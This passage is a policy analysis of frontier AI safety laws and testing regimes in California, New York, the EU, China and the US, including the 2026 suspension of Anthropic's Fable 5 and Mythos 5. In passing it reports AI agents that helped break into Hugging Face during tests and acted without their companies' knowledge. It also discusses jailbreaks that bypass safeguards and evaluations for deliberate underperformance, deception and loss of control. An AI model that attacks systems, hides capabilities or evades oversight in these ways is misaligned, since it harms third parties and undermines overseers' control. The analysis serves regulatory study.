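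The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations opposed the bill unless the legislature amended it further. They called a $1 million fine excessive for a paperwork error and wanted 60 days to correct mistakes. But $1 million is the maximum, and the amount depends on the severity of the violation. Their concern about the summaries of internal risk was stronger, because a state emergency office will hold information about the dangers of unreleased models that criminals and foreign governments have strong reasons to try to steal.

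### New York's prohibition, passed and then repealed

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before SB 53 was finalized. In a press release, the RAISE Act's sponsor, State Senator Andrew Gounardes (2025), asked whether parents would let a child ride in a car with no seatbelt or airbags. The comparison suited the bill because that version required safeguards in the product itself.

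The June text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) applied to developers that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train such models. Before deploying one, they had to implement a written safety and security protocol and describe the testing procedure in detail. The procedure had to establish whether the model posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", and whether people could increase that risk by modifying the model, running it with more computing power, combining it with other software or using it to create another frontier model. The act defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, through a weapon of mass destruction or serious criminal conduct by the model without meaningful human intervention.

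Developers had to implement appropriate safeguards and record their tests and results in enough detail for a third party to repeat the procedure. They could not deploy a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. "Deploy" included using the model, except to develop or evaluate it, so a company using a new model in its own accounts department would have had to meet the same standard. If a developer broke these rules, the attorney general could ask a court for an injunction and penalties.

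This was a testing mandate with a minimum standard, much like SB 1047. It left the testing to the developer, required neither an audit nor official approval, and did not define "unreasonable risk".

In her signing memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul objected to this kind of vagueness, saying that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Her complaint fits the June text better than it fits SB 1047, which listed factors for judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care. Legislators could have addressed it by defining the risk or letting an agency define it. Instead, they deleted the prohibition in the same amendment that gave a state agency the power to make rules.

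The law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that Hochul signed the original bill on 19 December 2025, legislators introduced the agreed amendment on 6 January 2026, and she signed the amendment on 27 March. The original text was due to take effect 90 days after signature, on about 19 March. The prohibition may therefore have been in effect for about a week, although the amendment also changed the effective date.

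The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repealed the entire June text and replaced it with one that mostly follows SB 53 word for word. The table compares the three texts.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | RAISE Act as amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since 1 January 2026 | Replaced | In force from 1 January 2027 |
| Who has the main duties | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million in annual revenue | Developers that have spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models | As in SB 53 |
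| What bars a release | Only the developer's own framework | An unreasonable risk of critical harm | Only the developer's own framework |
| Record of tests | Public summary of assessments | Detailed enough for others to repeat the tests | Public summary of assessments |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million per violation, according to Morrison Foerster |

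The last figure comes from Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, but some other summaries give $3 million for repeat violations. Both disclosure laws shorten the reporting deadline to 24 hours if an incident puts lives in imminent danger.

The amended act is a little stricter than SB 53 in places. A framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject, which might make it harder for company B to comply with only a sentence about appropriate methods. A developer needs the state's agreement to report on internal use less often than every three months. The 72 hours for reporting an incident start once the developer has facts supporting a reasonable belief that one has occurred, so it can't wait for a full investigation. But if an unaffiliated company has modified the model, the original developer's report may explain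 the limits of what it knows, according to the memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Business groups had asked California for more recognition of such changes.

A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, which already regulates banks and insurers, will administer the act and enforce parts of it alongside the attorney general, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*. Davis Wright Tremaine calls the department's rulemaking and enforcement powers broad. The department might use them to demand fuller descriptions of how developers test, but restoring a prohibition on release that the legislature had just repealed would be much harder.

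### Who checks that developers keep their promises

SB 53 doesn't make anyone responsible for routinely checking whether developers follow their frameworks. California's Office of Emergency Services must review the incident reports that developers send, but it doesn't have to compare a company's framework with what the company does. The attorney general can sue over a violation but doesn't have to look for one. SB 53 doesn't expressly entitle either office to see unredacted frameworks. An attorney general can usually demand documents in an investigation, but needs some reason to open one. New York's June text would have given state officials access to frameworks on request, with only the redactions that federal law required.

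Supporters of the law can answer that the promises are now binding. Anthropic argued in its letter that developers would have to honour the commitments in their frameworks or face monetary penalties. Until 2026, a company that skipped a test it had promised mainly risked embarrassment. It now risks a civil penalty, and possibly another if it falsely claims to have done the test. Many laws work without regular inspections and depend on complaints, insiders and the fear of getting caught.

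Both sides are right about the text, but they disagree about how likely anyone is to detect a breach. Company A promised to test its unrestricted model. Suppose it tests only the customer version, which refuses most questions about viruses, and reports that it found no serious capability. The published summary may not reveal which version the company tested. SB 53 would protect an employee on the risk team who told the attorney general, but not a contractor who had run the same test. If nobody reports the breach, the state may never find out, though an auditor with access to the test records probably would.

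Company B, which kept its vague promise, would pass such an audit. Only an outside standard or an adequacy assessment would reach it.

Official information about how the laws are working will come slowly. By 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and the two tiers of developer. From that date, the Office of Emergency Services will report annually on safety incidents, and the attorney general will report annually on whistleblowers. These reports will contain only anonymised, aggregated information and do not have to state how many developers complied with their frameworks. New York's new office starts its annual reports in January 2028 and can use them to recommend changes to the act.

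## Testing duties already in force in the European Union and China

The European Union and China already require some testing, while California and New York let developers decide whether to test a model. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them for large-scale risks, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce that duty since 2 August 2026. China requires providers of many public AI services to assess them before launch, mainly for prohibited content.

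### Documentation for every model, testing for the largest

The AI Act has two tiers of duties for general-purpose models. Article 53 covers every "provider", the Act's term for a company that develops such a model and places it on the European market. Providers must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. They must also give information to companies that build products on the model. Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) notes that free open-source models are exempt from the duties to draw up technical documentation and to inform these companies. None of the Article 53 duties requires a test for severe risks.

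Article 55 of the EU AI Act adds a testing requirement for general-purpose models "with systemic risk". Under the text in activeMind.legal's *Article 55*, their providers must evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (red-teaming). They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. A developer that runs no tests therefore breaks the Act, whereas under SB 53 it would break the law only if it had promised the tests in its own framework.

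Article 55 does not specify when the evaluation must take place. Recital 114, in the Act's explanatory preamble, calls for evaluation, particularly before a model first goes on the market. A recital can guide how a court interprets a duty but cannot create one.

Systemic risk in the EU AI Act is broader than catastrophic risk in SB 53. The Act ties it to "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and to effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage.

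Because such capabilities are hard to measure in advance, the Act presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must notify the Commission when a model crosses the threshold, and can then try to rebut the presumption by arguing that the model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. A small firm with a very large model has the same basic duties as Google.

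A model can come under these rules without any outside customer. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a provider also places a model on the market when it builds the model into its own AI system and then sells that system or puts it into service. Models used for purely internal processes can be exempt, but models with systemic risk cannot. The Act's definition of putting a system into service includes a company's own use in the Union. A developer that used a new model only in its San Francisco offices would probably fall outside the definition, and much of the internal use that worries Kwon and Casper happens in offices like those.

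### The Code of Practice, step by step

The Act leaves most of the testing method open. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which independent experts drafted and the Commission received in July 2025, supplies the detail. Its Safety and Security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) covers only models with systemic risk. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a developer that signs commits to a full risk assessment at least before placing a model on the market, and to lighter checks throughout the model's life.

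The developer first writes a framework, much as under SB 53. It must finalize the framework at least two weeks before the model goes on the market, then within five business days give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

Every signatory must then consider four systemic risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; large-scale cyberattacks; loss of human control over the model; and harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. SB 53 covers versions of the first three but not the last. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, for example to critical infrastructure or democratic processes, and write scenarios of how each one might occur.

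The next step is to analyse each risk, which involves testing the model. Samwald and colleagues set conditions for how developers run the tests but do not prescribe particular ones. The testers must draw out the model's abilities at least as well as the relevant criminals or other attackers could, and reduce the chance that the model deliberately underperforms. Where appropriate, they should have access to the version with the fewest safeguards. They must also test whether the safeguards can be bypassed. The chapter gives 20 business days of testing as an appropriate minimum for most risks and methods. Company A from the previous section would struggle to meet these conditions because it tested only a customer version that refuses most questions about viruses.

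Some of the testing has to be open-ended, to catch behaviour that nobody expected. The developer then combines the results with other evidence, such as expert interviews and records of past incidents, to estimate how likely each harm is and how severe it would be. The estimate can be a rating such as "moderate" rather than a number.

After the analysis, the developer decides whether the risks are acceptable, using its own criteria. For each of the four compulsory risks, it must define measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. It must also explain why its criteria keep the risk acceptable, and it must leave a safety margin for test errors. Suppose a company decides that a model is too dangerous without extra safeguards once it matches expert virologists at planning an experiment. If the model scores just below the experts,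 the safety margin may require the company to treat it as having reached that tier.

A signatory may continue developing, releasing or using a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards, restrict or withhold the model as necessary, and repeat the assessment. Company B's vague promise to use appropriate methods would not satisfy these rules, because the tiers have to be measurable. B could still set its tiers generously, but its defence would be weaker than in California. The AI Office can question whether the criteria meet the Article 55 duty to reduce systemic risks, while SB 53 mainly holds a developer to its own text.

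### When a developer can do without outside evaluators

Signatories must have both their own staff and independent external evaluators test the model. An evaluator counts as independent if it does not depend on the developer financially, operationally or managerially, and reaches its conclusions freely. External teams are entitled to adequate access, information and time, on the same terms as internal teams. Bommasani and colleagues had warned that nobody can judge an external evaluation without knowing such terms.

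One of two exceptions lets a developer skip outside evaluators if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. To qualify, the new model must not score more than negligibly higher on relevant benchmarks, and the developer must not foresee any materially different way for it to cause the harm. This exception would suit a smaller, cheaper version of an existing product. It should rarely help a company releasing its most capable model yet, since that model will normally score higher than its predecessors.

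The other exception applies if the developer searches early and still fails to appoint a qualified evaluator. Samwald and colleagues give the example of a public call open for 20 business days. The developer can then proceed without one, but it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. This exception is the more troubling one because it is most likely to apply in fields where few people can do the tests, which are also fields where an outside check would be especially useful. The chapter does not set a fee for evaluators, so a company could in principle attract no applicants because it offered too little.

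An early draft would have involved the government more directly. According to The Decoder, signatories would have had to ensure independent testing before deployment "such as by the AI Office and appropriate third-party evaluators". The final text does not include routine testing by the AI Office.

After release, signatories must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to a corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as similarly safe or safer. Signatories may not retaliate against researchers who follow basic rules, and they normally may not delay publication of a finding for more than 30 business days. These protections are close to the safe harbor that researchers asked American companies for in 2024.

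### The report to the AI Office

The developer records all this in a Model Report, which must reach the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market. The report justifies the decision to proceed and contains all the evaluation results that bear on the systemic risks. It must also describe how the developer ran the tests, what access and resources the testers had, and how the risks compare with and without safeguards. For each relevant evaluation, the developer must attach at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. A reader can use the samples to check whether a low score reflects a weak model or a badly designed test.

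An official who receives this report will learn far more than a reader of an SB 53 transparency report, but the public may not, because signatories publish only a summary of the framework and the report, and only where doing so is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

A developer that the AI Office considers to be acting in good faith may also submit the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as it promptly sends an interim report with its reasons for proceeding. Customers could then be using the model for three weeks before any official sees the complete test results. Even a report submitted on time may arrive on the day of release, which leaves officials no time to read it before the model is released.

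### Who signed, and what signing changes

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral AI among the signatories. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta is not on the list.

Article 55 binds companies whether or not they sign the Code. Signatories can show compliance by following the Code, which the Commission expects to reduce paperwork and increase legal certainty. A company that doesn't sign has to show by other means that its evaluations and safeguards are good enough. Meta can therefore use a different method, but it still has to test any model that carries systemic risk.

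It is less clear how much protection signing the Code gives a company. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a "presumption of conformity", meaning regulators will assume that a company following the Code complies with the Act. But according to the chapter itself, adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Both can be true if regulators can overturn the presumption, in which case a signatory that followed every step but designed its tests poorly might still face action.

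### What the Commission can do, and what it has done

The duties in Articles 53 and 55 have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission had no power to enforce them for the first year. For models already on the market at that date, the rules become enforceable after two years, in August 2027 (Hill, 2025, *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*).

The Commission can start by demanding documents and information. It can evaluate the model itself if these are insufficient to judge whether a provider complies, or if the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations*. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, it may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation and request access to the model through a programming interface or even its source code.

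Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission can then ask the provider to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million. The maximum under SB 53 is $1 million per violation.

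In the European Union, a developer that has assessed its own model and found the risks acceptable can release it without official approval. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, writes that the Commission can evaluate models before release. Article 92 lets the Commission inspect a model, but no article requires a developer to wait for an inspection or its result. To stop a release, the Commission has to act and justify the measure.

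The AI Office gets some warning, because a developer must notify the Commission soon after it knows that a model will cross the computing threshold, which can happen during training. Officials could use the following weeks to ask questions, but they would have to decide to do so for each model and would need enough staff to follow up.

So far the Commission has mostly requested information. The AI Office sent its first formal requests in late August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August. One set of requests concerned safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data. According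 to Mätzler, providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about Article 55, and the AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing.

Pressure grew after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had attacked other companies' systems during tests. In the best-known case, more than 700 OpenAI agents (copies of a model working on their own) helped break into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases". According to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), the Commission had not previously raised a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents.

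On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, asking how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and which incidents had occurred in Europe, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission still lacked an overall view and had learned of some cases from the press. The Code gives signatories two days to report that a model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, and five to report a serious cyber security breach, which includes the theft of a model's weights. SB 53 counts such theft only if someone is killed or injured. The Code's deadlines run from when a company notices an incident, so they are of little use if nobody notices, and Virkkunen told ECO that companies sometimes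 do not know what their agents are doing.

Virkkunen also told ECO that the Act obliges companies to have outside experts test very capable models. That goes further than Article 55, which requires evaluation but does not say who must do it. Recital 114 mentions internal or independent external testing. The voluntary Code firmly commits its signatories to using outside evaluators, with two exceptions. If the Commission takes her view in a formal case, a company that never signed the Code might have to defend testing only in-house.

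In November, the Commission was still analysing the replies to its first questions. Virkkunen called information requests the normal first step and said investigations could follow. No enforcement step publicly reported by the beginning of December went beyond such requests, so nobody yet knows what evidence the Commission would need before restricting a model, or how a court would review its decision.

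### China's assessment before a public launch

China regulates services offered to the public rather than models above a certain size. The Interim Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, a regulation in force since August 2023, cover these services, and technical requirements add practical detail, according to Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. Providers whose services could shape public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. These duties would normally apply to the provider of a general chatbot open to the public.

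The provider assesses its training data, model and safety measures, and submits the results as part of the filing. The filing is formally a registration, not a licence, but the provider cannot open its service to the public until the regulator accepts it, so in practice it works much like an approval. China is therefore closer than the EU to requiring approval, although for a different kind of risk.

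The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard that took effect on 1 November 2025, contains the current test. It follows a February 2024 technical document, reproduced in AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which was also written for providers' safety assessments. The "T" in the new standard's number, GB/T 45654, means it is recommended rather than mandatory, but it has practical force through its role in filing, which its introduction lists among its purposes. Companies subject to the test, including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, helped draft the standard.

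The standard describes three tests of a model's answers, with these minimum figures:

| What the test checks | Questions in the bank | Questions drawn at random | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether answers are free of the 31 listed risks | 2,000 | 1,000 checked by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% of answers |
| Whether the model refuses what it should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
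| Whether the model answers what it should answer | 500 | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

Only the 90% pass mark is in the main text. The other figures come from an appendix of reference methods, so a provider might justify a different procedure. The provider should update each bank at least once a month and reassess the service after an important model update.

The third test stops a provider from passing by making its model refuse every sensitive question. Its questions must cover China's political system, history, culture and ethnic groups, among other subjects. If a tester draws 300 of them, a model that refuses more than 15 fails.

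The provider must also check its training data. It may not use a data source if more than 5% of a sample contains illegal or "unhealthy" information. Under the appendix's methods, human reviewers then check at least 4,000 items of each type of training data, such as text or images, and at least 96% of those items must be acceptable.

The 31 risks are mostly about content. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", including incitement to overthrow the socialist system, harm to the national image, separatism, terrorism and pornography. Nine are forms of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as infringing intellectual property, and seven are violations of other people's rights, such as defamation. The last two concern inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services such as medical information.

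Biological weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of control are not on the list. Instructions for building a bomb for a terrorist attack would probably count under terrorism or national security, so the test might catch some dangerous answers. But it measures how often a model produces prohibited content, not what the model can do. A model with an expert's knowledge of viruses could pass by refusing the questions in the bank, and the test would not show what it could do for a user who got past the refusals.

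The pass mark is also better suited to regulating objectionable content than to preventing catastrophes. With 1,000 questions, a model could give up to 100 unacceptable answers and still pass. A regulator might tolerate that rate for mild regional stereotypes, but a single working recipe for a nerve agent could be enough for a mass killing. For the worst harms, a tester needs to know whether the model can produce such an answer at all, and an average over many questions can obscure that.

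CSET, which translated the Standardization Administration of China's standard, considers it unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given how fiercely Chinese companies compete and how quickly they replace their models. The standard defines generative AI services as only those offered to the public, so it does not require a company to test a more capable model that it keeps for its own researchers.

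## Government testing before release in the United States, September 2025 to June 2026

No American statute requires government testing of frontier models before public release. A Senate bill of September 2025 would require it, and by May 2026 five companies had voluntarily agreed to government testing. In June 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to design a voluntary scheme for models with advanced hacking capabilities. Ten days later the Commerce Department used export law to make Anthropic suspend its two most advanced models, which were already on the market.

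### A bill that requires a test but sets no pass mark

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who had outlined a licensing system in 2023, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) on 29 September 2025. The bill would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a testing programme for systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, whatever the developer's revenue. The energy secretary could propose a different definition, but Congress would have to approve it by joint resolution, so the threshold would be slow to follow changes in how companies train models.

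Developers would have to take part in the programme and give the secretary whatever materials it needs, which could include the model's code, training data and weights, the software that runs it, and details of its training and architecture. Anyone who holds the weights can run and alter the model without the developer's help, so the department could test far more thoroughly than outsiders who can only chat with the model. The department would also become an attractive target for thieves, and the bill contains no rules on how it must protect the materials.

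The programme would collect data on how likely a model is to cause an "adverse AI incident". The term covers loss of control, deception of the people running the system, use as a weapon by a foreign adversary or terrorist group, and threats to critical infrastructure. It also covers significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labour markets, harms that no laboratory test could measure well. Testers would have to attack the model at least as skilfully as real-world jailbreakers (people who get around a model's safeguards). The developer would receive a formal report on the risks the testers found.

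A model would have to undergo this process but would not have to pass it. The bill prohibits deployment only if the developer has failed to take part or to hand over materials. If the department found that a model could guide an amateur through making a nerve agent, the bill would not stop a developer that had cooperated fully from releasing it the next day. The bill contains no federal safety criteria for deployment, although Nextgov described deployment as conditional on them.

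S. 2938 is less clear about timing. It sets no deadline for the tests and does not expressly require them to be complete before release. A company could argue that it complies once it has enrolled and answered every request. The department could reply that taking part means finishing the tests. If a court accepted the department's reading, the department could delay a release indefinitely by asking for more material, even though the bill gives it no power to reject a model.

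A violation, such as withholding model weights, would carry a fine of at least $1 million a day, with no maximum. The prohibition on deployment covers only systems released externally, and Kwon and Casper read the bill's enforcement as limited in the same way. But the fine also applies to a developer that refuses to take part, and the bill's definition of a developer includes someone who has taken steps to start a training run. The department might therefore be able to fine a company over a model it had not released, provided the company intended it for commerce.

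Within 360 days of enactment, the secretary would have to recommend to Congress a permanent system of federal oversight, including any licensing requirements. The department would also have to develop options for managing superintelligence, "including potential nationalization". The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Like the California Report, the bill treats better evidence as the first step towards regulation, but federal testers would gather it themselves. By June 2026 the bill had two cosponsors and had not moved since it was referred to committee on the day it was introduced, according to Legisletter's bill-tracking page, *S. 2938*.

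### Testing by agreement

Federal testers were already examining models with the companies' consent. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that evaluates AI models, was the US AI Safety Institute until the Trump administration reorganised it. MeriTalk reports that OpenAI and Anthropic made agreements with the institute in August 2024, and that CAISI has since renegotiated them to reflect the administration's priorities. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

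CAISI can evaluate these companies' models before and after public release. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers often supply versions with reduced or no safeguards. The tests focus on national security. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments, where officials can presumably compare a model's answers with classified information about weapons.

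By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. If the count began with the agreements of August 2024, that is about two a month. NIST does not list the models or say how long each evaluation took, so it is hard to judge from the total how thorough the work was.

Recipients of the test results aren't required to act on them. NIST describes the agreements as supporting information-sharing and "voluntary product improvements", and mentions no power to delay a release. The announcement doesn't commit CAISI to publishing its findings on American models. CAISI has published some of its work, including an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which Budd (2026) cites as an example of useful public research.

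That citation comes from a letter of 30 June in which Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked two White House officials about reports that CAISI had received instructions to stop publishing its test findings (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026). In August Khanna (2026), a Democratic representative, complained that CAISI was refusing to publish findings on content manipulation by Chinese AI. The letters don't prove that anyone gave such an instruction, but they show that members of both parties could no longer assume that CAISI would publish its findings. Two sources quoted in Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* said that testing continued.

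### The executive order of 2 June

In the spring of 2026, models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview turned Washington's attention to hacking. The House Republican Policy Committee (2026) describes the danger as systems that can find unknown software flaws by themselves, write working code to exploit them and run complex operations with minimal human help. Defenders can use the same skills to find and repair flaws before attackers can exploit them. Officials therefore had reason to worry about public release, but also to want early access for themselves and for companies that run critical infrastructure.

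The White House abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft order in late May, after inviting leading AI executives, as Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, recounts. One difference between the two versions was how long the government could have a model. The draft allowed up to 90 days and the signed order allows up to 30, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Some in the industry had wanted 14. (A Senate bill later in the year proposed 45 days.)

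Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) on 2 June. It gives agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency, after consulting other officials, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

This threshold depends on what a model can do rather than on its training compute, so it could cover the kind of small, specialised hacking model that Newsom thought SB 1047 would miss. But because the benchmark is classified, a developer can't work out from its own budget whether its model will be covered, and has to ask the government. The order would not cover a model with expert knowledge of biological viruses but ordinary hacking skills.

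Agencies must also design a voluntary framework with developers. A company could use it to ask whether its model is covered, give the government access, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" to receive the model early. The 30 days are counted back from the release to those partners, not the public release. If a company planned to give its model to selected banks and utilities on 1 September, officials could have access from 2 August. The order sets no minimum wait between the partner release and the public release.

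The order does not require officials to reach a verdict or write a report during the 30 days, although people often call this a 30-day review. Developers can decline to take part without breaking any rule. Biden's 2023 order, by contrast, required companies to report their red-teaming results. Trump's order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. The text does not mention CAISI, although the commerce secretary must be consulted through the head of NIST, CAISI's parent agency.

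The sentence on licensing prevents agencies from interpreting that section as giving them a licensing power, but it doesn't take away powers that other laws already give them.

### How Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went offline

On 12 June, the Commerce Department directed Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The directive also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not block only foreign users at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

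Mayer Brown cites public reports that an American company had warned senior officials about a way to bypass the models' safeguards and use their hacking skills without restriction. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes something much less serious. Anthropic wrote that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially consisted of asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. According to Anthropic, the demonstration it reviewed found a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the matter down, but the government's letter gave no details of its concern, so outsiders had little to check either account against.

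The government had also helped to test Fable before its launch. According to Anthropic, federal testers, Britain's AI Security Institute, private organisations and its own staff had together spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that opens up a wide range of dangerous capabilities. Anthropic said it had warned at launch that narrower jailbreaks would exist, and argued that a general standard of recalling models over a single narrow jailbreak would halt almost all new releases.

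CAISI seems to have tested the model again days before it went offline, but Transformer reports that CAISI's evaluations had little influence on the outcome. Transformer attributes the decision to a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. Supporters of a testing law can cite the episode as an example of what happens without agreed criteria. But it also weakens their assumption that better tests lead to better decisions, since the government had test results and apparently made little use of them.

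The government lifted the restrictions in stages. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed some trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again. Fortune (2026) quotes his letter as saying that Anthropic's work with the government had "yielded significant progress". The same day, at the government's request, another developer released new models to a small group of partners first. Mayer Brown quotes that company as calling this a "short-term step" while officials worked out a repeatable process. The arrangement was formally voluntary, but the Anthropic letter two weeks earlier had given developers good reason to agree.

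Lutnick withdrew the controls entirely on 30 June, citing a new evaluation of the risk that the models would end up in the wrong hands, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to actively look for security problems and address them, according to a letter seen by Reuters and reported by DW. After almost three weeks, Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July (Bove, 2026).

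### Whether using a model is an export

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Lawfare explains that the letter takes effect at once, without the public consultation that a new regulation would normally need. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the department regularly uses such letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, but it had never used one this broadly.

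The letter relied on two provisions. A provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation lets the department require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The regulation fits the letter badly, because the letter also cut off people with no evident connection to those services, such as a schoolteacher in Canada. Mayer Brown considers the worry about foreign spies factually plausible, given the models' reported skills, but finds no precedent for a licence requirement that covers every foreign person in the world.

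Both provisions also depend on there being an export. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. But a Fable customer sends a question and gets an answer, and never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat this as a release of the technology. The department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. A bill pending in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department power over remote access, which would be unnecessary if it already had that power.

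The government's best reply may be that some of the technology does leave through distillation, in which a foreign laboratory puts a huge number of questions to a model and trains its own model on the answers. The Harvard essay counters that the deemed-export rule expressly excludes the running version of ordinary software, even though people can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Lawfare's analysis was more favorable to the government, finding "at least a facially plausible legal framework", but it was written before the letter became public.

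A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its authority. The controls were withdrawn a week later, so a court may never decide that question in this case.

Even if the department's theory is sound, export law is an odd substitute for a power to stop unsafe releases. It restricts users by nationality, and Americans lost access to the models under the letter only because Anthropic couldn't separate them from other users. A company that had already verified its customers' citizenship could have kept serving Americans, including any who used the models for crime. The export rules also exempt some widely published software, so they might not cover a model whose weights anyone can download.

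Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block releases through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", but that this order did not qualify.

### OpenAI's proposal for a mandatory evaluation

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a policy paper proposing federal law, is dated 2 June, the day Trump signed his order. It has no legal force and contains no bill text. It proposes that Congress adopt the common elements of state laws such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act, displace state laws on the same risks, and make CAISI a permanent institution with its own funding.

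Once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity, the most capable models would have to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release. Evaluators would examine what the model can do, how well its safeguards work, and how much risk remains in the version that customers would get. They could recommend changes but could not approve or block the release. The developer would decide whether to release the model, then publish the findings and explain how it had responded.

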